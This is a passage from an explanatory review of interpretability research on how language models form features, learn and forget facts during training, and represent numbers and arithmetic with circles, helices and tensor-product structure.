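Most of the other features begin to form near step 1,000. Some appear abruptly and others build up slowly, and once formed, most last for more than 60 percent of the checkpoints. A feature's decoder vectors from before and after step 1,000 are nearly perpendicular. After that, the vector rotates only gradually, so its direction at the end of training still resembles its direction just after step 1,000. A probe trained on the finished model would therefore be of little use at step 500, even if the model already encoded the information. The exact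 timing is uncertain because the neighbouring checkpoints are at steps 512 and 2,000.

The loss falls steeply well before step 1,000, so the model must be learning something else first. Ge and colleagues compared the model's predictions with the frequencies of single tokens and of pairs of adjacent tokens. Early in training, the predictions matched both, and the loss was close to the level achievable from these frequencies alone.

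The researchers also used simple rules to identify some familiar types of feature in Pythia-6.9B. Previous-token features, whose activity depends on the token just before the current one, appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. If a text contains "hafnium carbide" and later "hafnium", an induction feature is active on the second "hafnium" and helps the model predict "carbide". It makes sense that previous-token features appeared first, because the attention heads that perform induction rely on other heads that carry information about the previous token.

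For features in general, the trend from simple to complex is weaker. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the complexity of 100 randomly chosen features from 1 (a single word) to 5 (a rich theme across varied contexts). The ratings correlated at 0.31 with the training step at which each feature was strongest, so complexity accounts for only about 10 percent of the variation in timing. We therefore couldn't reliably predict that "iron" forms before "energy" just because it is a simpler concept.

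### When a feature begins to matter

A crosscoder learns to reconstruct a model's hidden states, but much of a hidden state may have little effect on the model's next prediction. In *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026) broke the hidden states of seven models into components at eight checkpoints, then looked for a small subset that could replace the full set. Reconstructing the hidden states required 73 percent of the components, counted by weight. Only 6.6 percent were needed to largely preserve the model's predictions, with a drop in accuracy of 0.8 percentage points (all three figures are medians). A feature may therefore form at a different point in training from when the model starts to use it.

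Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, measure the latter. They trained crosscoders on sets of three checkpoints from three models with about a billion parameters each: Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual BLOOM. The task was subject–verb agreement, such as continuing "The teachers near the desk" with "are" instead of "is". A feature's effect at a checkpoint is how much the model's preference for the correct verb would fall if the feature's activation were zero. The researchers estimated this from gradients, which is faster than performing every ablation but less certain. They then computed each checkpoint's share of the total effect:

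RelIE_c = |effect at c| / Σ |effects at all three checkpoints|

A feature with effects of 0.2, 1.2 and 0.6 at three checkpoints has 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 of its total effect at each, so it matters most at the middle one. Effects a hundred times smaller would give the same shares, so the researchers first selected the features with the largest effects.

In Pythia, accuracy rose from about 50 percent (chance) to over 90 percent between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, or roughly steps 64 to 2,000. This period includes the turn that Ge and colleagues found. A feature for the word ending "-ans", as in "vans", had shares of 0.53, 0.33 and 0.15 at 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. A feature for plural nouns that describe people, such as "students" and "bloggers", had shares of 0.02, 0.68 and 0.30. The model thus came to rely less on word fragments and more on grammatical categories. New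 features continued to become important long after accuracy had levelled off, so a stable test score doesn't mean that the underlying concepts have stopped changing.

The study is about grammar. Its finding closest to science is a feature that detects compound nouns, regardless of their meaning. The feature is particularly active in scientific writing, on phrases such as "pair correlation function".

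Training may also start to shape a concept before a probe can read it well. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) examines gradients, which show how the loss would change if a hidden state moved slightly in each direction. It measures the share of the squared gradient that lies along the directions a probe uses for a concept, and compares it with the share expected for random directions. In a hidden state with 1,024 entries, a random direction would capture 1/1,024 of the squared gradient on average. If the probe's direction captures eight times as much, it scores log₂ 8 = 3. Concept Energy is this score minus the score of a probe trained on random labels, as in Hewitt and Liang's control task.

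They tracked 12 linguistic concepts, such as parts of speech and types of named entity, over 19 checkpoints. Concept Energy first peaked before the steepest rise in the probe's score for 11 of the 12 concepts in Pythia-410M and for 9 in Pythia-1B. For some concepts, Concept Energy rose again much later, when the probe's score was no longer changing much. A probe's learning curve can therefore suggest that a model has finished learning a concept when training is still acting on it.

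### Do physics features form before chemistry features?

In *The Birth of Knowledge*, Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) tracked features for academic subjects, including physics, mathematics, chemistry and biology, during the training of Pythia-12B. They ran about 26,000 multiple-choice questions through the final checkpoint, trained a sparse autoencoder with 512 features on the hidden states at the last token of each question, and then applied it to 25 checkpoints. Some physics and mathematics features were active from the first steps. Chemistry and biology features stayed at zero until about step 10,000, then rose steeply, and nearly all were active by steps 30,000 to 60,000. The researchers suggest that physics and mathematics had an advantage because numerical, symbolic and formal language is common in the training text.

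This is weak evidence about when a model learns physics. The autoencoder keeps only the strongest feature for each question, so some feature is always active, even in a network with random weights. A physics feature that is active after one step can't reflect knowledge of physics. The study also uses a dictionary from the end of training, even though directions in Pythia change sharply near step 1,000. The subject labels are also loose. The physics features include "Real-world Mathematical Applications", while "Natural Phenomena and Processes" counts as both a biology and a chemistry feature. A crosscoder trained on all 25 checkpoints would be a fairer test.

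### How a model learns to recall facts

It is hard to know how often a model has encountered a fact in real text, or whether it could have inferred that fact from others. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems by training small transformers on biographies of invented people. Each person had a unique name and six attributes, such as birthplace, university and employer, none of which could be worked out from the others. They wrote many templates for each type of sentence and held some back for testing, so that a model couldn't succeed by repeating a sentence from memory.

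Training went through three phases. First, the model learned how common each value was, such as how often each city occurs as a birthplace, without connecting the values to individuals. Its loss fell to the lowest value possible without that knowledge. For atomic numbers, that value would be ln 118 ≈ 4.8 if all 118 elements were equally common. The loss then plateaued for a period nearly proportional to the number of people in the data. Finally, the model learned which attributes belonged to whom.

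Zucchet and colleagues attribute the plateau to the time it takes to build an attention circuit for recall. Take the sentence "James Frida Zhu is a native of Shanghai". In a trained model, recall works roughly like this:

1. An early attention layer gathers the parts of the name at its last token, "Zhu".
2. The MLPs at that position add what the model has stored about this person.
3. At "of", a late attention layer picks out the birthplace and carries it to where the model makes its prediction.

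When the model gets "Shanghai" wrong during training, the correction must travel back along the same route, from "of" through attention to the MLPs at "Zhu". Until the late layer attends to the name, most of the correction goes to irrelevant words, so the MLPs learn slowly.

To test this, the researchers trained new models from scratch but replaced their attention weights with those of a reference model at different stages of its training. New models given weights from after the plateau had no plateau. Weights from later in the plateau generally worked better than earlier ones. Those from steps 500 and 1,000 worked worse than an untrained model's, probably because the reference model then attended to words like "native" and gave little attention to the name. This is good evidence that attention was the bottleneck, at least in a small model with a single type of task.

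The plateau was shorter when some people appeared more often than others. The probability of the person ranked r was proportional to 1/r^α. With α = 0, everyone is equally common, and with α = 0.7, the first person appears about 126 times as often as the thousandth. The plateau was shortest for α between 0.6 and 0.8. Seeing a few people often helps the model build the circuit, which then works for everyone else, but the model takes longer to learn the rare people once the plateau is over. Training on a subset of the people first and then on all of them equally gave better results than any fixed distribution tested. If chemistry works the same way, the many texts about iron and gold could help a model build a circuit for looking up the properties of elements, which it could then apply to hafnium.

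### How many mentions are enough?

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, counted how often real facts occur in training text. They used two sizes of OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and an older open model, GPT-J. For each of about 25 relations, such as the capital of a country, they tested whether a single linear map could replace the model's computation from the subject to the answer:

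o ≈ W s + b

Here s is the subject's hidden state in a middle layer and o is the final hidden state that produces the answer. W is an average of Jacobians, as in the Jacobian lens, but computed from only eight examples of the relation. To test the map, the researchers used it to edit hidden states. For example, they might edit the state for Miles Davis to make the model name the guitar as his instrument instead of the trumpet. A relation's causality score is the share of such edits that work.

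The score correlated strongly (0.82) with how often a relation's subjects and answers occurred together in the training text, and less strongly with how often either occurred alone. The score was above 0.9 once the average pair had occurred together about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B. In a corpus of 2 trillion tokens, 1,000 times is once every 2 billion tokens. The timing of the exposure made little difference. Relations that were frequent enough already had good linear maps after 41 billion tokens.

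These thresholds are averages over whole relations, so they don't give the minimum exposure for a single fact. A model can also answer correctly without a good linear map. In the most scientific relation the researchers highlight, which links stars to constellations, a star and its constellation occurred together only about 21 times on average. OLMo-7B still named the right constellation 84 percent of the time when given a few examples, although the causality score was just 44 percent. The researchers observed frequencies without varying them, so some other difference between common and rare relations could contribute to the correlation.

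A model may need less exposure to recall facts correctly than to form a linear map. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the same OLMo-7B on 1,197 general facts in 12 languages. Its accuracy in English reached about 80 percent after 50,000 steps and then barely improved. Across all languages, the probability of correct recall rose with the logarithm of a fact's frequency, with a correlation of 0.93. For English facts, a cutoff of 108 documents mentioning both subject and answer best separated the facts the model recalled from those it didn't.

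That cutoff classifies 82 percent of the English facts correctly, which is only slightly better than guessing "recalled" every time, since the model recalls about 80 percent of them. It is more useful for predicting which facts the model will fail to recall, because the model recalled only seven facts that fell below it.

The exception was that the model could recall some rare facts in other languages because their English versions were common. This happened mostly for relations that involve names. Chemical formulas and units might benefit similarly because they look much the same in most languages, but the study didn't test them.

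### Why frequency isn't the whole explanation

In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) labelled the people, places and things mentioned throughout English Wikipedia, including mentions by pronoun, and trained models of up to a billion parameters on that text alone. They used labels because a text search for "Buffalo Bills", the American football team, misses sentences that only call them "the team", while a search for "Buffalo" also finds the city and the animal. They tested the largest model every 20,000 steps and compared what it had learned and forgotten with how often each fact had occurred between tests.

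Frequent facts were easier to learn overall, but the model forgot 5.2 percent of the facts that had occurred more than 1,000 times and learned 8 percent of those that had occurred 1 to 10 times. How texts refer to things may partly explain this. Among frequent facts, those the model got right had more often appeared in passages that explicitly named both the subject and the answer. A model may learn less about hafnium from a passage that names it once and then uses "the metal" or "it" than a count of mentions suggests.

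What a model already knows also affects how quickly it learns new facts. In *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?*, Ou, Yao and colleagues (2025) continued training several small models on facts about fictional people. The models learned new facts faster about people they already knew than about strangers. They also learned rare facts less well than frequent ones. Tests suggest that this was because they represented the rare facts poorly, since the recall circuits had enough capacity. This fits the account of Zucchet and colleagues, in which a model uses the same circuit for everyone but must store each person's details separately in its MLPs.

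### Falling loss and collapsing recall

Companies and laboratories often adapt a finished model to a specialised field through continued pretraining on text from that field. They usually judge progress by the loss, which can be badly misleading. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026) trained OLMo-7B and two Llama models on updated Wikipedia pages related to 100 people and places. After each pass through the text, they asked the models ten questions about each person or place.

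The loss fell steadily while the models repeatedly learned and forgot facts. The longest run trained Llama-3.2-1B on each subject's main page 100 times. Its recall score rose from about 30 percent to a peak of 37 to 38 percent after three to five passes, then dropped to between 20 and 23 percent and stayed there. The model therefore ended up worse at answering questions about those pages than it was before the run. Its score on general reasoning and knowledge questions fell from 50 percent to below 30 percent within the first ten passes.

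The researchers also traced the parts of the network involved in recall. Many of the connections changed after a single pass, and the circuit kept shifting. Zucchet and colleagues saw similar forgetting when they trained their models on new invented people. Knowledge of the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before the models had learned much about the new ones. Attention patterns stayed almost the same, which suggests that the loss was in the facts stored in the MLPs. Mixing in some of the old biographies helped the models recover but didn't prevent the initial drop.

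A hundred passes over 100 pages is far more repetition than in ordinary pretraining. Mousavi and colleagues also trained instruction-tuned models on plain text, so some of the decline may come from the models getting worse at answering questions in the requested form. Even so, the early peak shows that the lowest loss doesn't reliably identify the checkpoint with the most knowledge.

Putting the right document in the prompt worked much better than training on it. For the less common people and places, training improved Llama-3.1-8B from 44 to 47 percent at its best checkpoint, but with the document in the prompt, it reached 70 percent. Even these less common names each appeared in at least 1,000 documents of OLMo's training corpus.

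### Rare technical terms

None of these studies measured how many mentions a model needs to learn a technical concept. "Iron" and "energy" are common enough to far exceed any of the thresholds above, but an obscure mineral's density may appear in only a few dozen documents. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes failures on rare and domain-specific knowledge as persistent and poorly characterised. In the LMEnt suite, increasing model size from 170 million to a billion parameters helped with facts found in at least 100 passages but made little difference for rarer ones. These models are tiny by current standards, but *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) cites evidence that the gap between common and rare knowledge also persists in larger ones.

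The same paper reports a positive association between facts that occur exactly once in the training data and a model's capacity for scientific discovery. So rare technical statements may help a model even if it can't recall each one on request.

The thresholds for general facts may also be too high for some scientific ones. Someone's birthplace has to be memorised because nothing else about the person determines it, but much of chemistry is more regular. Hafnium lies directly below zirconium in the periodic table and behaves very much like it, so a model that encodes the table's groups could predict a good deal about hafnium from a handful of mentions. The results of Ou and colleagues also support this, since a new compound of familiar elements is more like a new fact about a known person than a fact about a stranger. Hafnium's melting point is harder to infer from its neighbours, so learning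 a number like that is probably more like learning a birthplace.

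## Numbers, arithmetic and other mathematical concepts

A model has to memorise hafnium's melting point, but it could either compute 37 + 85 or memorise the answer, since there are only 10,000 sums of two whole numbers below 100. Researchers have traced addition further inside language models than any other piece of mathematics. The models encode a number partly as a set of angles and add two numbers largely by adding their angles, which looks like neither a memorised table nor the column method taught in schools.

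### A number as a size and a set of angles

A number's last digit can be represented by the angle of a hand on a clock face with the digits 0 to 9 spaced 36 degrees apart. Counting upwards moves the hand round once every ten numbers. More generally, on a circle of period T, the number n sits at the angle 360° × n/T. A circle of period 2 separates even numbers from odd ones, and a circle of period 100 gives the last two digits.

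Adding two numbers means adding their angles and dropping any full turns. On the circle of period 10, 37 and 85 have angles of 252° and 180°. These sum to 432°, which is one full turn plus 72°, the position of the digit 2.

| Period | Angle of 37 | Angle of 85 | Angle of the sum | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 180° | 0° | Even |
| 5 | 144° | 0° | 144° | Remainder 2 after division by 5 |
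| 10 | 252° | 180° | 72° | Last digit 2 |
| 100 | 133.2° | 306° | 79.2° | Last two digits 22 |

The circles don't distinguish 122 from 22 or 222, so the model also needs the number's approximate size, which it can encode along a straight line. Any estimate between 72 and 172 is enough to identify 122, because it is closer to 122 than to 22 or 222.

The smaller circles protect against small errors, even though the circle of period 100 already contains the last digit. Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on that circle, so a small error turns 22 into 23. On the circle of period 2 they are 180 degrees apart, so the same error does not turn an even number into an odd one.

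A hidden state contains coordinates instead of angles, and adding angles then requires multiplication:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

With α = 252° and β = 180°, these give 0.31 and 0.95, the coordinates of the point at 72°. Adding two vectors doesn't produce such products, so some nonlinear part of the network, most likely an MLP, must compute them.

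### Testing the circles in three language models

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for this scheme in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models got 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 percent of the 10,000 sums right.

First they ran the numbers from 0 to 360 through GPT-J and took the hidden states after the first layer. A Fourier transform, which splits a signal into waves, showed strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10. For numbers below 100, the direction along which the states varied most also increased roughly in line with the number's size. The researchers added a circle of period 100, partly because people write numbers in base 10. Their formula for the hidden state of n is

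h(n) = C · (n, cos(2πn/2), sin(2πn/2), …, cos(2πn/100), sin(2πn/100))

The list has nine entries, one for size and two for each of the four circles. Regression finds the matrix C. A line combined with one circle is a helix, so they call the whole shape, which has four circles, a generalised helix.

To test whether the models use the nine-term helix formula, the researchers replaced a real hidden state with the formula's output during a run. If the model is computing 12 + 85, for example, replacing the state at "12" with the real state for 37 should make 122 more likely. In GPT-J, the real state raised the score of the new answer by 8.34 on average at the best layer. The helix raised it by 7.21, or 86 percent as much. The nine directions that capture the most variation in the states raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial in the number raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled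 order had no such effect, so the formula isn't flexible enough to fit the numbers in any order.

A helix for the sum also fits well at the last token, where the model predicts the answer. In GPT-J, a few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, carry the helices of the two numbers to that position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix of the sum, and later layers turn it into scores for the answer tokens.

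Kantamneni and Tegmark saw the two angles go into the MLPs and the angle of the sum come out, but they couldn't isolate the multiplication in between. The MLPs could be using another method, since earlier researchers had found two different ones, nicknamed the Clock and the Pizza, even in one-layer transformers trained on addition with wrap-around. The helix of the sum also explained less of the behaviour of Llama-3.1-8B than of the other two models. Gemma 2 9B, which splits numbers into single digits, must need a further procedure to combine the digits.

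### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) concluded that language models have no single method for arithmetic. They studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in four models, chiefly Llama-3-8B. For each operation, they picked the 200 most important neurons in each of 16 middle and late layers and plotted when each neuron was active.

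By the researchers' criteria, 91 percent of the selected neurons follow at least one simple rule. For example, one neuron is active when the answer to a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the tokens in that range. Others respond when the first number is even. For 226 − 68, many neurons with overlapping rules each add a little to the score of 158 until it is the highest, though no single neuron identifies 158 as the answer.

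Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems where the rule applies, and by less on other problems. The rules built up gradually during training. In Pythia-6.9B, they already accounted for most of the model's arithmetic at step 23,000, the earliest checkpoint tested that could do arithmetic well, and there was no sign that they had replaced an earlier method.

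The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds to even numbers depends on a number's position on the circle of period 2. One that responds to answers between 150 and 180 could depend on the number's size or on an arc of a large circle. Nikankin and colleagues accept that these circles are part of the mechanism, but think they are not all of it. The remaining dispute is whether the neurons work together as one organised calculation. Sorting them by rule can't settle this, because people chose the rules, and a neuron counts as following one if the overlap is as low as 60 percent.

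### Why a wave in the embeddings isn't enough

The scheme of circles depends on our decimal system, which suggests that models learn it from the way people write numbers. In *Convergent Evolution* (2026), Fu, Zhou and colleagues investigated how. They looked at the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999, before any layer had processed them, and found waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every system they tested, including transformers, language models with other architectures, and simple word embeddings such as GloVe.

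The waves even appear in simple counts of each number in the training text, presumably because people favour round numbers. These counts involve no knowledge of arithmetic, so the waves alone are poor evidence that a model has learned anything about remainders. A stricter test is whether a linear probe can read n mod T, the remainder when n is divided by T, from the embedding of n. For T = 10, this remainder is the last digit.

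Fu and colleagues proved how the two are related. Let e(n) be the embedding of n, and N the number of embeddings. The Fourier transform at frequency ν is

F(ν) = (1/√N) Σ e(n) exp(−2πiνn)

Adding up its squared length at the frequencies that belong to period T gives the power

Φ_T = ‖F(1/T)‖² + ‖F(2/T)‖² + … + ‖F((T−1)/T)‖²

Their Theorem 1 has two parts:

- If Φ_T = 0, no linear probe can predict n mod T better than chance.
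- For any T ≥ 2, any C > 0 and any ε > 0, there are embeddings with Φ_T > C from which no linear probe can predict n mod T with accuracy above 1/T + ε.

So a wave is necessary for reading the remainder, but even an arbitrarily strong one doesn't guarantee it.

To see why, we can sort the numbers into T groups by remainder and take the average embedding of each group. Φ_T/N is the variance of these averages. If it is zero, all the groups have the same average, so a linear probe cannot separate them. If it is large, the averages are far apart, but the groups may still overlap if the embeddings within each group are spread out widely enough.

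A simple case of the construction in their proof encodes each number as one value, its last digit plus the number formed by the digits before it. For example, 37 becomes 7 + 3 = 10, and 128 becomes 8 + 12 = 20. The average value rises steadily from 49.5 for numbers ending in 0 to 58.5 for numbers ending in 9. The wave of period 10 is about a hundred times as strong as waves of nearly the same period. But 19, 28, 37, 46, 55, 64, 73, 82, 91 and 100 all have the value 10, so knowing that the value is 10 doesn't help in guessing the last digit. The same is true of almost every other value. The best possible guesser would get 10.9 percent of last digits right from these values, compared with 10 percent by chance.

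Something like this happens in real networks. Fu and colleagues trained models with about 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of web text. They scored the probes with Cohen's κ, which corrects for guessing:

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

On this scale, expressed in percent, 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

| System | κ for even or odd (T = 2) | κ for last digit (T = 10) |
|---|---|---|
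| Transformer | 96 | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet, a newer recurrent network | 95 | 78 |
| LSTM, an older recurrent network | About 0 | About 0 |
| Number frequencies alone | About 0 | About 0 |

For the transformer, these scores correspond to accuracies of 98 and 87 percent. The LSTM has more power at period 10 than the transformer, but its group averages differ mostly in directions where the numbers within each group vary even more. Its best ratio of separation between groups to spread within them is about a hundred times smaller than the transformer's. Adding residual connections, which let each layer add to a running sum as in a transformer, was enough to make remainders readable from the LSTM.

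Even in the transformer, remainders that don't fit the decimal system are hard to read. κ is only 35 for remainders after division by 4, and close to zero for division by 3, 7 and 9.

These findings weaken studies that infer from waves alone that a model understands remainders. The evidence for the helix is less affected, because Kantamneni and Tegmark also changed the hidden states and saw the answers change.

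### What the text contributes

Fu and colleagues then damaged the training text in different ways and trained a new transformer on each version. The waves looked nearly the same every time, but the last digit became harder to read.

| Training text | What the change removes | κ for last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Nothing | 85.4 |
| At most 8 numbers per sequence | Some links between numbers | 77.2 |
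| At most 2 numbers per sequence | Most links between numbers | 53.0 |
| At most 1 number per sequence | All links between numbers | 45.0 |
| Cut into 64-token windows | Distant context | 72.0 |
| Cut into 8-token windows | Most context | 51.7 |
| Cut into 4-token windows | Nearly all context | 47.4 |
| Cut into 2-token windows | Everything except one neighbouring token | 40.6 |
| Numbers replaced with those from another sequence, in order | Links between numbers and the surrounding words | 28.8 |
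| Each number redrawn at random, with the same overall frequencies | All links between a number and its context | About 0 |

The last row shows that frequency is enough to produce the waves but not readable remainders. Readable remainders require training on numbers in context, and several kinds of context help. A model trained on text where no two numbers appear together still reaches a κ of 45.0, so the words around a number provide much of the information. When the researchers kept the order of the numbers but moved them into unrelated text, κ was 28.8, so the order also provides some information.

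Word2vec reached only 29.3 on the undamaged text. Word statistics can place months and years on smooth curves, as the symmetry argument predicts, but a transformer learns considerably more about remainders from the same text.

The readable version also seems useful. When Fu and colleagues further trained two of these models on six-digit and nine-digit addition, the one first trained on the original text learned markedly faster than the one that had seen random numbers. However, the probes examined only embeddings. In the experiments on GPT-J, the helix became much more effective after the first layer, so a model with poor embeddings might still form good circles in later layers.

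### Learning circles from sums

A transformer can also learn readable remainders from arithmetic alone, depending on how the tokenizer splits numbers. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on only addition problems. These models learned no language, so the results don't show what happens in ordinary text training.

With one token for every three digits, 412,737 + 105,685 becomes two smaller problems. The last tokens add up to 737 + 685 = 1,422, but the model has to write 422 and carry the 1. Every output token is therefore a sum modulo 1,000:

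c = (a + b + carry) mod 1000

Here a and b are the tokens at the same place in the two numbers, and c is the token at that place in the answer. The model uses the same vectors to read number tokens and to score them as answers, so this pushes the embeddings towards circles whose periods divide 1,000, such as 2, 5 and 10. For problems with up to nine digits, the probes for these periods were almost perfect with both optimisers the researchers used.

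When both numbers and their sum each fit into a single token, the sum never exceeds 999 and nothing wraps around. In this setting, the remainders remained almost unreadable, and the embeddings varied with the optimiser and random seed. With the AdamW optimiser, one run eventually learned to solve new problems and another never did.

The researchers also changed the number system. A transformer trained on sums in base 15 learned remainders for 3, 5 and 15, but they could read no remainders from one trained in base 16. They attribute this to the factors of each base. A problem modulo 15 splits into separate problems modulo 3 and modulo 5, just as one modulo 10 splits into 2 and 5. Since 16 is a power of 2, it can't be split this way. So periods of 2, 5 and 10 aren't universal, and models learn them because people count in base 10.

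### One adder for numbers, months and weekdays

Llama-3.1-8B calculates weekdays by ordinary addition rather than by rotation around a circle. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that it does the same for months and for hours on a 24-hour clock. To find the month six months after August, it treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February.

The researchers located the addition by training sets of up to 16 directions for patching. With the right directions for the input month, for instance, copying "October" from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should produce "December". This worked more than 95 percent of the time just before the MLP in layer 18. Just after that MLP, the success rate for copying the input month was about 80 percentage points lower, but copying the answer now worked almost perfectly. The model thus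 combines the month and offset in that one MLP, at the last token of the prompt.

The model can't be using the circle of months to do the addition there. Feucht and colleagues found that circle at the word for the month in every layer, but they couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer at the last token until layers 22 to 25, well after the addition.

The best evidence for a shared adder comes from patching between tasks. Copying the model's internal representation of the answer from "6+8=" into a question about months tended to make it say "February". Across months, weekdays and hours, such patches succeeded at least 40 percent of the time, and for months they did about as well as the unpatched model. In the other direction, copying from "six months after August" into an addition problem made the model write 14. Patches in this direction worked in over 60 percent of cases and never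 made a month more likely. They also kept sums that lead to the same month distinct. Although 3 and 15 both stand for March, the model wrote 3 when the patched sum was 3 and 15 when it was 15.

The count of successes includes cases where the model wrote 114 instead of 14, an error one would expect from circles that give only the last two digits. The researchers suggest that the model doesn't encode the hundreds digit because calculations with months never require it.

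Trained directions can exaggerate an effect, as Tanyel and Ayvaz found for film reviews. That is less of a worry here because Feucht and colleagues trained the directions for each task separately, and patching between tasks still had the predicted results.

The 28 neurons most important for addition in that layer are about 0.2 percent of those in its MLP. Switching them off reduced accuracy on addition from 95 to 24 percent, while switching off all the others in the MLP reduced it only to 86 percent. Each of the 28 is active at regular intervals, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, and writes to the circle of the same period. When just the two neurons for period 2 were switched off, the model's predictions spread to neighbouring answers, so the smaller circles do make the result more precise.

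These neurons also come closest to performing the multiplication that was missing in GPT-J. A neuron in Llama multiplies two readings of the hidden state. In questions about months, weekdays and hours, 17 of the 28 take one reading mainly from the starting point and the other from the offset. One neuron is active when the hour is a multiple of 5 and the offset leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. In plain addition, however, all 28 mix the two numbers in both readings, so they only partly match the formulas for adding angles.

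This result also narrows the dispute about heuristics. Each neuron follows a simple rule of the kind Nikankin and colleagues described, but the neurons for one period write vectors whose sum has the correct angle, which is more orderly than a set of unrelated rules.

The steering experiments are less convincing than the patches between tasks, which used values that the model had produced itself. Feucht and colleagues used probes trained only on addition to set the angles in other tasks. For "four months after March", changing the sum from 7 to 6 should produce June instead of July. The method worked for all the tasks, but only when they enlarged the circles to ten times their natural radius. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary of the work for general readers, calls the account "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason.

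The finding covers only one model and questions that count forwards. It is also unknown how the model turns 14 into February, a step where many mistakes may arise. For example, the model gives the wrong month for "twenty months after October". When the researchers copied its answer into an addition problem in such cases, the model wrote the correct sum (30 in this example) 63 percent of the time.

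### Do clearer circles give better answers?

If a model uses circles to add, making the circles more exact might improve its answers. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, using Llama-3.1-8B and 1,074 questions about months. In each question, the month's number and the offset add up to at most 96. The model was always right for sums up to 12 but got only 36.3 percent right overall.

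They trained a small set of extra weights to move the encoded months and offsets closer to their ideal positions on circles of period 2, 5, 10 and 20. They used only sums up to 24, and the loss did not include the model's answers. Accuracy on all the questions still rose to 73.3 percent, slightly above the 71.9 percent from ordinary training on correct answers.

Another test complicates this apparently strong support for the circles. When Todd and colleagues copied only the improved circles into the original model, accuracy rose only from 36.3 to 37.3 percent. Copying the same number of random directions did no better. Copying the 16 directions in which the trained and original models differed most recovered most of the gain. Training for clearer circles must therefore have changed something else that mattered more. It may have improved the conversion from sums to months. If the original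 model often has the right sum already, a cleaner version of the inputs wouldn't help it.

### How expressions fit together

Unlike addition, subtraction depends on the order of the numbers, so a model has to encode which comes first to distinguish 7 − 4 from 4 − 7. Order also matters in logic, since "if P, then Q" doesn't mean "if Q, then P". If a hidden state were just the sum of one vector per symbol, it would be the same for both orders, just as co-occurrence statistics are the same for F = ma and a = Fm.

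McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested one solution, which Paul Smolensky, one of the researchers, proposed in 1990. Each symbol has a vector f, and each position, or role, has a vector r. The tensor product f ⊗ r is a table of every entry of f multiplied by every entry of r. Adding these tables for all the symbols and passing the result through a linear map gives the hidden state:

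h = W(Σ f ⊗ r) + b

In a small example, the vectors for 4 and 7 are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and so are the vectors for "first" and "second". The sum of the tables has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) for 4 − 7, and rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) for 7 − 4. These sums differ, whereas adding only the vectors for 4 and 7 gives (1, 1) for both expressions.

The researchers' method, DISCOVER, fits this formula to a model's hidden states. They applied it to OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20b on six tasks, including expressions such as 7 + −6 × 3 and syllogisms such as "No polite agents are painters. All gamblers are painters." People had to choose the roles in advance, such as "second number, negative, after a plus sign" for arithmetic. DISCOVER then replaced the expression's hidden states at every token and layer with the formula's output. The model answered almost as accurately as before, with the largest drop, 2.4 percentage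 points, in arithmetic.

They also edited parts of an expression. For −2 + 3 × −4, they subtracted the vectors for 3 in its position and added those for 8, which should change the answer from −14 to −34. Such edits worked 97.8 percent of the time, and so did swapping the positions of two numbers. The average success rate over 31 types of edit, including logic, code and grammar, was 90.3 percent. Replacing a symbol usually worked almost as well when they changed the hidden state only at that symbol's token. Moving a symbol to a new position worked much less well that way, so the model seems to spread information about structure over several tokens.

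For arithmetic, however, this evidence doesn't show that the model combines a general "3" with a general "second position", because it might instead have a separate vector for each pairing. McCoy and colleagues showed that their method, DISCOVER, can't distinguish these possibilities using only the pairings it was fitted to. It reproduced an artificial model well even though that model had an unrelated random vector for every pairing. On pairings left out of the fitting, DISCOVER failed completely for that model but did well for a second artificial model that combined symbols and roles.

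Researchers applied the same test to GPT-OSS by leaving out certain pairings, such as 3 as the first number. For problems with two unfamiliar pairings, placing the two symbols at random would succeed half the time. In the runs used to tune the method, DISCOVER scored 94 percent on syllogisms and 100 percent on code, but only 43 percent on arithmetic. Arithmetic was also the only task on which it did not beat this baseline in the final tests.

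The failure doesn't prove that GPT-OSS stores every pairing separately, because there are only ten digits, and leaving out several at each position gives DISCOVER little to learn from. McCoy and colleagues also point out that noise can hide a real regularity. So far, the evidence for composition is good in logic, but composition is unproven in arithmetic. One might expect the reverse from the orderly circles.

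### Functions, derivatives and theorems

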